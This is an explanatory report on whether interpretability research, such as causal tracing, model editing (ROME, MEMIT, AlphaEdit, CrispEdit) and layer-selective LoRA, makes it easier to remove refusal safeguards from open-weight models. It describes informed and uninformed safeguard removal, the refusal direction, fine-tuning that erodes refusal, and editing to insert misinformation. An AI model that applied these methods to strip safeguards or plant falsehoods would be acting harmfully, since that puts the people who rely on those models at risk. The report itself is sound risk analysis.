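# Interpretability-guided fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards from open-weight models

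## The question and the background it needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its output, by examining the numbers inside it as well as the output itself. Some of this research links a behaviour to a particular layer or group of weights, and engineers have started to use such findings to decide which parts of a language model to retrain. People who want to remove a model's safeguards can read the same papers, and they can freely modify open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The question is whether knowing where to intervene in a model helps them remove its safeguards.

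Interpretability researchers have raised this worry themselves, though mostly in a sentence or two near the end of a paper. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), a study of how parts of a model work together on single prompts, mentions the concern that someone could "surgically modify safety-relevant circuits in open-weight models". *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) contains a similar remark about sharper localization, meaning more precise ways to find the part of a model that carries a behaviour or a fact. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, call its techniques inherently dual-use. All three raise the possibility without saying how much the research would help an attacker. The amount matters because almost any knowledge about a system helps an attacker a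 little.

### Layers, weights and activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, is the model's internal state. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Ministral-8B, the model that Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) used in *MechSparse*, has 36 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token.

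Each layer has two parts. The attention part mostly moves information from one token's position to another. The second part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately, and seems to do much of the recall of facts. Barez and colleagues write the arithmetic of one layer in a form that comes down to this:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

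After the last layer, the state equals the initial state plus everything that each attention part and each MLP has added. The model then turns this final state into a prediction of the next token. This additive structure explains why it makes sense to look for the location of a behaviour, since a researcher can remove one term from the sum, or swap it for another, and see how the output changes. The terms are not independent, however, because each layer computes its contribution from what the earlier layers have added. A change in layer 10 therefore alters the input to layer 11 and every later layer.

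A model's weights are the entries of the matrices in its attention and MLP parts. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, and the running state consists of them. Much interpretability work reads activations, while fine-tuning changes weights. Someone who learns that a behaviour shows up in the activations at a certain layer therefore still has to work out which weights to change, and those weights may be in a different layer.

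### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text and picks up most of its knowledge, including knowledge of dangerous subjects. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. This can include supervised training on example conversations, some of which show an assistant declining a harmful request, and preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that people or other models have rated above the alternatives. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes preference training as the usual way providers make a model refuse harmful requests before release.

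So a model learns to refuse late in training, after it has acquired its knowledge. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as solving a routing problem, in which the model already represents harmful content internally and training connects that representation to a refusal instead of an answer. Barez and colleagues report a similar view from earlier work, in which safety training forms a "wrapper" around abilities that it leaves intact. If that is right, someone who removes the refusal does not need to teach the model anything, because any dangerous knowledge it has was already there.

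In this report, a safeguard is a protection trained into the model's weights, mainly the habit of refusing dangerous requests. Companies also use separate software, such as classifiers that block dangerous prompts or answers. Those filters are not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

### What changes when the weights are public

Some developers let the public use a model only through an app or only through a programming interface, and some also let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers. An open-weight release goes further and lets anyone download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from open-source release, because most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

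A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up several means of control. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists checks on who the users are, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy it. All of these require the developer to control the interface between user and model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer may ship filters with the weights, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. After downloading the model, people can copy, modify and host it where its developer cannot see it (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

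The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy from somebody who kept one.

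Open weights have large benefits too. People with few resources can adapt a model to a minority language, or run it on confidential records without sending them to a company. Outside researchers can study the model, and much interpretability research depends on this access. For example, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* needs the weights and activations, so, as the paper points out, it enables no new attacks on closed models. This largely confines the question to open-weight models, although Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use an open model to look for flaws in similar closed ones. The best open models are also close behind the best closed ones. In February 2026, their report put the gap at less than a year.

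### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it takes a lot of memory because the computer must hold both the model and a record of how each weight is changing. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) put the requirement at 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

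W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes B and A and never touches W. The number r, called the rank, is far smaller than d or k, and this makes the add-on small. It also restricts what the add-on can do, because BA can alter the matrix's output in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues bet that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few such directions, and in their experiments with GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough. B starts out as all zeros, so that BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. At the end the user can add BA into W for good, and the result has the same size and speed as before.

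A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, A and B have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78 percent of the number in the original matrix. An engineer who attaches one such add-on in every layer of a 32-layer model has 4,194,304 weights to train, compared with 1,048,576 if they choose only 8 of the layers.

Reducing the number of trained layers from 32 to 8 saves much less than three quarters of the computing time, because every training example still passes through the whole model. LoRA cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000, but memory use fell only by a factor of about three and a half, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran about 25 percent faster. A good choice of layers might give a better result for the same effort, or the same result with less damage to the model's other abilities.

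The choice of which weights to train affects how well a model learns. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the add-on could hold. In the same experiments, add-ons on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than add-ons on the MLPs alone, even when the two had almost the same number of trainable weights (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion, on an 8-billion-weight model).

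The engineer must then decide where to put the budget. Ha Xuan and colleagues observe that most practitioners follow convention and attach the same add-ons in every layer, whatever the task. They reason that if a task depends mainly on a few components, the add-ons belong there, and that interpretability ought to be able to identify those components. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) starts from the same idea and picks layers for each task before training, by disabling parts of the unmodified model and measuring how much performance suffers. Both papers address ordinary tasks. The worry about safeguards is that refusing harmful requests is a behaviour like any other, so the same reasoning applies to it.

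### Losing safeguards by accident and on purpose

Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken refusal. Guo and colleagues took models that refused nearly all harmful prompts and fine-tuned them on harmless examples that included no refusals. They gave the models harmful prompts from a standard test set and had another language model judge whether each answer was unsafe. After only 100 harmless examples, the share of unsafe answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent. For comparison, they trained a model on science questions and then applied the same fine-tuning, and it lost only about 10 percent of its accuracy. Random examples increased unsafe answers about as much as examples the researchers had selected because they conflicted with the safety training.

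The 85.7 percent figure is the worst case across several model families, alignment settings and datasets, not a typical loss. Barez and colleagues also cite work attributing part of the damage to badly chosen training settings, which a careful developer could avoid. Still, the direction of the effect is well established. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own customer questions may make it refuse much less than it did when downloaded, and may not notice because the model still answers those questions well.

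Someone who removes safeguards deliberately wants the refusals gone and the model's abilities unchanged. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Uninformed removal* uses ordinary fine-tuning and requires no knowledge of how refusal works inside the model. *Informed removal* uses a finding about the model's internals, such as the refusal direction, a direction in the running state whose strength largely governs whether the model refuses. Interpretability is partly responsible only for the difference between the two.

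Accidental loss is relevant to that difference in two ways. It suggests that removing safeguards deliberately might take little effort, even without knowing which parts of the model they depend on. It also gives well-intentioned developers a reason to want the same information as an attacker, because they would want to know which parts to leave unchanged when fine-tuning a model without breaking its refusals.

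Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make the work burdensome. If they are right, the only open question about removing a safeguard from an open-weight model is how much work it takes.

### The argument in five premises

The papers that voice the worry do not spell out the reasoning behind it. Put in full, it needs five premises:

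1. Safeguards sit in a limited part of the model, and researchers can find that part.
2. The part they find is a better place to intervene than other parts.
3. Intervening there costs less than uninformed removal.
4. The saving matters, given how cheap uninformed removal is.
5. Defenders do not gain as much from the same knowledge.

If all five premises hold, research that locates safeguards on balance makes open-weight models easier to misuse. The argument needs all five, but people who find the worry obvious have often considered only the first.

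Studies of refusal itself are relevant to premise 1. Researchers alter or disable part of a model and see whether it stops refusing, or they measure how many layers, weights or directions refusal involves. These experiments are easy to overinterpret. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

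Premise 2 is a separate claim from premise 1, though the two can look alike. A component may show a behaviour most clearly without being the best place to change it, in part because later layers respond to whatever an edit does. The evidence comes from model editing, in which researchers directly change selected weights to alter a fact or a behaviour, and from trials that compare layers chosen by interpretability with layers chosen at random or by a simple rule. Most of this work concerns facts and everyday tasks. It applies to safeguards only by analogy, and choosing layers by interpretability could work better or worse for safeguards than it does for those tasks.

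The right evidence for premise 3 is a direct comparison of methods on the same model, with the same final drop in refusals and the same tests of what the model can still do. The comparison has to count the computing time, data and skill each method requires, the damage it does to the model's other abilities, and any work needed to locate the safeguard. A published finding may spare the attacker that work, or the attacker may have to repeat it for each new model.

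Premise 4 depends on how much money a method saves in absolute terms. A 90 percent cut saves $90 on a $100 job and $90,000 on a $100,000 job, and only the second saving is likely to change who can afford the job. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar test for releasing a model, called marginal risk, which is how much the release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. One can apply the same test to a published finding. Money may also be the wrong measure. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so a finding that lowers the skill required could matter even if removal was already cheap.

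The evidence on premise 5 comes from attempts at defence. Some developers try to protect or repair the parts of a model that carry refusal, and others try to train tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that survive deliberate changes to the weights. Timing favours the attacker, because a developer must build the defence before release and cannot make anyone install a later fix, while an attacker can apply new research to a model released earlier. Defences can also help the users whose safeguards would otherwise fail by accident, since no attacker is trying to get around them in those cases.

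Premises 4 and 5 also depend on each other. If uninformed removal takes so little effort today that no finding about a model's internals could save an attacker a meaningful amount of work, premise 4 is false and the argument fails. But if defenders later learn to build safeguards that resist ordinary fine-tuning, uninformed removal will become harder, and knowing a way around those safeguards will become more useful to an attacker.

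## Finding where a behaviour sits and changing it: the evidence from model editing

Premise 2 is that the place where researchers find a behaviour is a better place to intervene than others. Work on model editing tests this fairly directly. Researchers have located hundreds of individual facts inside language models, such as which city a landmark stands in, and then tried to overwrite those facts. People mean several things when they say where a model keeps something, and separating these meanings helps in interpreting the results.

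### Four meanings of "where"

One kind of evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. If a probe can predict from the activations at layer 10 whether a sentence is in the past tense, that information is present at layer 10. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, which looked for sentence length, syntactic categories and semantic roles. They urge care in interpreting the results, because a model can carry information that it never uses.

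Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't, and copies a single state from the first run into the second. If the second run then produces the behaviour, that state was enough to restore it. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on a component. The researcher removes the component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and checks whether the behaviour breaks.

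Finally, a researcher can change the weights in one place, measure how well the new behaviour takes hold and how much else breaks, and repeat this in other places. Someone who wants to modify a model cares about the results of this test, so the other tests are useful to them only if they predict those results.

A small made-up model shows how the tests can disagree. Suppose it identifies the Space Needle's city by adding up points for each city, and two layers, A and B, each contribute one point for Seattle. A probe can read "Seattle" from the running state after layer A and after every later layer. If a researcher ablates either layer alone, the other's point remains and Seattle still wins, so this test implicates neither. Patching implicates both, because if the researcher scrambles the name "Space Needle" so that neither layer contributes, restoring either layer's contribution brings the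 answer back.

Now suppose somebody wants the model to answer "Paris". A and B also handle Seattle's other landmarks, so changing them would damage those answers. A later layer, D, has room for a new entry that adds three points for Paris. D is the best place to edit, although it played no part in the original answer.

### Tracing and rewriting a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing, along with an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt in three ways:

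1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher records every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean state for one token at one layer and lets the model compute everything after it.

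The score for that token and layer is

indirect effect = probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − its probability in the corrupted run

Repeating the last run for every token and layer gives a map of the states that can restore the fact. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to answer there. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention later carries this information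 to the end of the sentence.

ROME puts that conclusion to use. It changes the second of the two matrices in a middle-layer MLP, W, and treats it as a lookup table. The vector k that enters W is the key, which here stands for the subject, and the output Wk is the value, or what the layer recalls about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the editor first computes the key, by running short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the vectors that reach W at the last token. Next the editor searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, while leaving the model's general description of the Space Needle alone. The last step changes W so that k produces v:

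W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The difference v − Wk is the gap between the desired output and the layer's current output. The matrix C is a covariance, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes what other keys usually look like. Of all the matrices that map k exactly to v, the edited matrix changes the outputs for those other keys least, in the least-squares sense. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. A rank-one LoRA update has the same form but is learned through training, whereas ROME computes its update from a formula once it has k and v.

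A small example shows the arithmetic. Let W and C both be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Let the key be (1, 0) and the new value be (1, 1). W turns the key into (1, 0), so the gap between the new value and the current output is (0, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (0, 1), and the term to add is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0). The new matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It turns the key into the new value, (1, 1), and still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1).

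The edit doesn't change the output for the second key, because that key is at right angles to the first. A key that partly overlaps with the edited one, such as (0.6, 0.8), is affected. Its output was (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and is (0.6, 1.4) after it. If that key stood for another Seattle landmark, the model might now give the wrong location for that landmark too.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to measure the success of an edit and this kind of spillover. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to insert, rewordings of it, and prompts about similar subjects that the edit should leave alone. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one for 100 percent of the statements and 96.4 percent of the rewordings. The model still preferred the right answer for 75.4 percent of the prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1 percent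 before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the statements just as reliably but reduced that figure to 40.4 percent.

They also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, it worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and edits at layer 18 generalized best to rewordings. These locations roughly matched the tracing map, which they took as confirmation that the map shows where the model stores facts.

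### Editing thousands of facts

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. They traced facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and chose layers 3 to 8 as a group. For each fact, MEMIT computes the state the model should have reached by the end of this range, then spreads the required change over all six layers. It works upwards and recomputes the activations after each layer. Within a layer, one formula handles the whole batch:

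Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts side by side, R contains the differences between the wanted and current outputs, and C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, with a weight that sets how strongly the edit favours old associations over new ones. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7 percent of the facts, compared with 21.0 percent when ROME was applied to one fact after another.

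The damage still builds up when edits are made in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a gradual decline followed by collapse under both methods, although MEMIT's gradual phase lasted much longer. To address this, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) constrain each edit in *AlphaEdit*. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which those keys have almost no component. AlphaEdit then projects every edit onto these directions, so multiplying the edit by one of those keys gives practically zero and the layer's output for that key is practically unchanged.

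In the 2 by 2 example, suppose the editor wants to protect the key (0.6, 0.8), which the ROME edit disturbed. The edit can then respond only to the direction at right angles to that key, (0.8, −0.6). Without the term that AlphaEdit adds to keep edits small, the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.25). It turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and leaves the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But the key (0, 1), which the ROME edit did not affect, now gives (0, 0.25) instead of (0, 1). If the editor protects that key as well, no direction remains for the edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, which leaves more room for edits, but that room is still limited.

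After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, Fang and colleagues reported 98.9 percent success on CounterFact for AlphaEdit, against 65.7 percent for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same figure for AlphaEdit, 99.25 percent, but when they continued to 5,000 edits, success fell to 49 percent, about what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. They also found that an editing method that works on one open-weight model may fail on another. Among newer models, AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but barely changed the success rate on Phi-3, and it reached only 45 percent on Gemma-2. They suspect this is because of the models' architecture. Phi-3 merges matrices that AlphaEdit treats as separate, and Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the running state.

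CrispEdit, from Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, protects the model's abilities more directly. It measures how fast the model's error on a reference set of text would grow as the weights move in each direction, and allows changes only in directions where the error stays nearly flat. In symbols, it lowers the error on the new facts subject to

(θ − θ₀)ᵀG(θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

where θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after the edit, G records the curvature of the error on the reference text, and ε is a small tolerance. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every direction AlphaEdit allows is also one that CrispEdit allows, and CrispEdit usually has many more to choose from.

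They compared the methods on 3,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, letting the model write its answers freely. Earlier tests had typically supplied the start of the correct answer and checked whether the model continued it. The table gives the share of successful edits with and without a question-answering context in the prompt, along with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

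| Method | Success with context | Success without context | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5 | 73.5 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9 | 0.0 | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5 | 75.5 | 22 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 min |

The fine-tuning method in the table edits a single layer, which its developers chose by trying out settings, without tracing any facts. With context, it matched AlphaEdit's success, took about a twentieth of the time and left the exam scores intact. Without context it did clearly worse, and its performance dropped at 10,000 edits because a single layer has limited room. The two methods differ in more than their choice of layer, so the comparison can't isolate the value of tracing, but it does show that editing can work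 well without it. CrispEdit's gains over AlphaEdit also came from better ways to avoid damage, not from better ways to find facts.

### Whether tracing tells an editor where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) isolated whether tracing helps with editing. Meng and colleagues had shown that, on average, facts trace to the middle layers and edits work best there. Hase and colleagues instead compared tracing results with editing success for each fact. If the model stores one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, editing each fact should work better at the layer where it is stored.

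They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that each one gave them something to locate. For each fact they ran causal tracing on the MLPs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. Many facts traced to places outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then inserted a false answer with ROME at each of nine layers between the first and the last, and computed

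rewrite score = (probability of the false answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the false answer's probability all the way to certainty.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, and the tracing effect alone 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent, so the tracing effect added almost nothing once the layer was known.

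The 94.7 percent figure needs some care. ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer they tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from the last layer, where edits did worse, and there was little difference among the others for tracing to predict. Other tests in the paper leave more room. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one layer or five, and on five different tasks:

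- inserting a false answer, as before;
- making the model give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject;
- erasing the fact, by making the true answer less likely;
- strengthening the fact, by making the true answer more likely;
- forcing the true answer even when noise hides the subject.

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its clearest contribution, about 3 points, came from fine-tuning on the last task, which Hase and colleagues had designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible and which has little practical use. Tracing was no real help on the erasure task either, which is the task most like removing a behaviour. The main result also held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts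 by ablation.

Hase and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it, as layer D does in the made-up model above. A strong enough contribution at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others have added to the running state. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They note a difficulty with this idea but don't resolve it. Other work found that swapping layers around badly damages a transformer, so it ought to matter where information enters.

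Their other explanation is that causal tracing shows which states carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, but editing requires knowing which weights to change. A trace can therefore be correct and still be no guide to editing. Researchers also commonly check interpretability claims by editing the component they found and treating a successful edit as proof that it was the right one. If edits succeed nearly everywhere, a successful edit is only weak evidence for such a claim.

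Tracing is still useful to editors. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing the importance of the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there. But tracing each fact separately failed to improve on a sensible default layer. Somebody who wants to change refusal is dealing with one general behaviour, so they need a good default more than a separate map for each prompt. Interpretability could supply that default, but so could trying a few layers and comparing the results. The experiments also involved short English statements and models of at most 6 billion weights. Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, and a tendency to refuse across thousands of different requests is even less like the single facts they tested.

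### Replies from research on unlearning

Unlearning means removing particular information, such as somebody's phone number, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Removing a behaviour is more like unlearning than like inserting a false fact, and some researchers think localization matters more for unlearning. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localization makes the unlearned information harder to bring back.

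This is hard to test because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the location themselves. They further trained two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on text that included details about invented people. When a training example contained such details, they let only a randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights change, with a different 5 percent for each of six groups of people. They could then check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights.

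Existing unlearning methods had not targeted the weights that held the information. On a scale where 1 is perfect targeting and 0.5 is chance, the best of them scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, even though it had stopped the model from giving out the addresses. Boglioni and colleagues also tested a simple method that used the known location of the information in the weights, and it scored 0.915. They then trained the unlearned models a little further on other personal records to see whether the deleted addresses would resurface, and the model treated with the simple method leaked the fewest.

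This is good evidence that targeting the true location can help, at least when the goal is a lasting deletion. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers supplied the location instead of finding it with an interpretability technique. The advantage over the best existing method also disappeared for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Finally, the training procedure confined the information to known weights, but ordinary models may spread it out, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge.

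Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows where to intervene to remove it. They placed invented facts in known parts of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, some in its original weights and some in a LoRA add-on. Given one fact of each kind, their locator ranked the pair correctly about 98 percent of the time. They then tried to unlearn 36 facts by intervening in each place. Intervening where the fact was stored worked better in 17 of the 36 cases, while intervening in the add-on worked better in 35. Always choosing the add-on would therefore have been a better rule than choosing the place that stored the fact, even if the locator had been perfect.

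Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing which weights to update, using a set of invented author biographies. Each method could change about six million weights, and the score rewarded forgetting and penalized damage to everything else. Choosing weights at random did better than seven of the nine other methods, including one based on activation patching, under both training objectives they tried. Two methods beat it by small margins. They call these comparisons descriptive and say the results do not mean that localization is uninformative. Their own method estimates the wanted and unwanted effects of applying the planned update to each group of weights. The groups it selected for the two objectives overlapped very little, which suggests that the best place to intervene depends on the intervention as well as the model.

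Fine-tuning changes the weights over many steps, so a map made beforehand of which components matter may go out of date during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that methods based on gradients, which measure how the error would respond to small changes in each weight, were better at identifying components that would matter later. Outdated maps are less of a concern for ROME, which makes its change in a single step.

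Together with Hase and colleagues' results, these studies weaken premise 2 but do not refute it. Knowing the true location helped in *LACUNA*, but methods that try to find it mostly did no better than a default or random choice. Separate experiments test whether interpretability does better at choosing layers for ordinary fine-tuning.

### What editing offers someone with bad intentions

Model editing creates a risk separate from the removal of safeguards. Someone could download an open-weight model, insert a falsehood, and upload the altered copy for others to use. Meng and colleagues warned in the ROME paper that direct editing could add "malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data" to a model. Hase and colleagues call editing dual-use and think that interpretability may one day make harmful edits more effective, though they consider this far removed from what they tested.

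Every CounterFact edit inserts a falsehood, so results on the benchmark show how well this works. Inserting a single false statement almost always succeeds, and the edit usually survives rewording. These figures overstate the practical success because they mostly compare the probabilities of two answers. Suresh and Hariharan found that models could score as well as the original AlphaEdit paper reported and still write incoherent text, though they could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code was the cause. Edits are also narrow. Meng and colleagues note that editing a model to place the Space Needle in a new city does not change its answer when asked for that city's landmarks, so an inserted falsehood can contradict the model's other answers.

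The same approach may extend beyond facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME and other editing methods to moral judgements, mostly in GPT-2 XL. The researchers skipped causal tracing and used the default layer from a standard editing toolkit. Their study therefore can't show whether a traced layer would have worked better, but it shows that someone using a packaged method needs to know little about the inside of a model. Hase and colleagues did compare traced layers with others, mainly for inserting false statements, and found that almost any layer would have worked.

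A single careful edit leaves most related answers unchanged, but thousands made in sequence can ruin a model. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model started with a score above 0.8 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions and ended below 0.1 after 10,000 edits. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes requests a model should refuse with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, its score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The other three models started from lower scores and changed much less.

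So harmless edits, like harmless fine-tuning, can disturb refusal. However, the XSTest score falls both when a model answers dangerous requests and when it refuses innocent ones, and by that point the model was also failing at ordinary questions. Large-scale fact editing is therefore a hazard for well-meaning users and a poor way to get a capable model without safeguards.

Editing can also leave traces. A ROME edit adds multiples of the same row of numbers to the rows of one matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern may help an investigator identify the edited layer. Anyone who has the original model can compare the two sets of weights, but someone who has only the edited copy would need a technique like this. It relies on ROME's edits being rank-one, and methods that change several layers at once leave a different pattern.

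None of these experiments planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase in the prompt. Their figures for success and damage apply to false statements and, at most, moral judgements. Detecting an edit also matters less for safeguards than for misinformation, because someone who removes refusals for their own use doesn't need other people to trust the model, as someone spreading a falsehood does.

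## Choosing layers for fine-tuning with interpretability

Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact within a model did little to help choose where to overwrite it. Fine-tuning might be different, because it adjusts many weights over many steps, and some layers may learn a task more easily than others. Interpretability-guided fine-tuning uses a finding about a model's internals to shape this training. It can help researchers choose which layers or smaller components get LoRA add-ons, or influence what the model learns, for instance by keeping it from becoming more flattering while it learns something else. The experiments below involve ordinary tasks such as maths and translation, or attempts to keep unwanted traits out of a model.

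### How a selector scores components

A selector is a rule for ranking a model's components so that the highest-ranked ones get the add-ons. Ha Xuan and colleagues compared several selectors on two kinds of component, MLPs and attention heads. Heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Four of the selectors are simple:

- choosing components at random;
- choosing those with the largest weights;
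- choosing those with the largest activations on example prompts from the task;
- choosing those with the largest gradients on such prompts.

None of these tests whether a component produces the behaviour in question. A causal selector does, by activation patching. One of the tasks was to extract names from Swahili sentences, so Ha Xuan and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a name or its type. They ran the model on the altered sentence, restored one component's activation from the original sentence, and measured how far the original answer recovered:

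score = (log p(patched) − log p(altered)) / (log p(original) − log p(altered) + 0.05)

Here p is the probability of the original answer in each run, and the 0.05 keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero. Suppose the log probability is −0.2 for the original sentence and −2.2 for the altered one, and restoring a head raises it to −1.7. The head has recovered 0.5 out of a possible 2.0, so its score is 0.5 / 2.05, or about 0.24. The final score is an average over up to 64 sentence pairs. Because two components can compensate for each other, as in the made-up model with layers A and B, the full version of the selector also patches some pairs of components within a layer and credits both.

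Patching every component is slow. Ministral-8B has 36 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 1,188 components. Patching each of them on 64 pairs takes about 76,000 runs of the model, while measuring activation size takes 64 runs.

### A direct comparison with cheap rules

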